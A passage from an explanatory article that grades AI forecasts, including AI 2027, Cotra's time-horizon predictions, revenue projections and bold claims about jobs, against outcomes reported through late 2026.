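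That grade depends on the averaging method. In February, weighting each category of prediction equally gave 58–66%, while weighting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from things like benchmark scores and data centres, and that AI's boost to research, which drives the whole scenario, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI was accelerating progress as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Either the boost grew very fast in nine months or at least one of these estimates is badly off.

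Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show the risk of overcorrecting. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra called this forecast far too cautious and guessed over 100 hours. In November, METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. If the longest horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 35 hours by the end of December, within the January range, and 100 hours only in June 2027.

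The comparison isn't quite fair, because METR's 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks, while Cotra was forecasting results on tasks like the old ones. The old tasks could no longer measure such long horizons, so nobody can grade the forecast properly. On the available figures, though, the January forecast was closer than the revision.

### How forecasts of effects have turned out

Forecasts of AI's effects on the world have been wrong in both directions. Revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that its largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies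 by the end of the year may turn out too high.

Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. They also expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, which Todd considers correct. The technology has progressed much faster than expected with little change in employment or output, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but their view explains the revenue much less well.

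Famous predictions about jobs did worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven bold public claims, five of which had come due by September. One correctly predicted that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four wrongly predicted that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

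Todd judges company leaders more kindly, saying that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. The five claims in the ledger were deliberately chosen as the loudest, and they are far too few to give a success rate. But the different outcomes of the predictions about a mathematics medal and radiologists' jobs are what one would expect if AI can do defined tasks well before it can do, or is allowed to do, a whole job.

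Hardly any of the scored forecasts concern open-ended action itself, because such questions take longer to resolve and are harder to define. The nearest is a passage in *AI 2027* about mid-2025. It predicted that companies would advertise agents as personal assistants that could, for example, order a burrito, but that few people would use them. It also predicted that specialised coding agents would begin to change programming. Lifland and Kokotajlo, the forecasters best known for fast timelines, judged both predictions broadly right. They had correctly expected the first agents to be "impressive in theory" but unreliable in practice.
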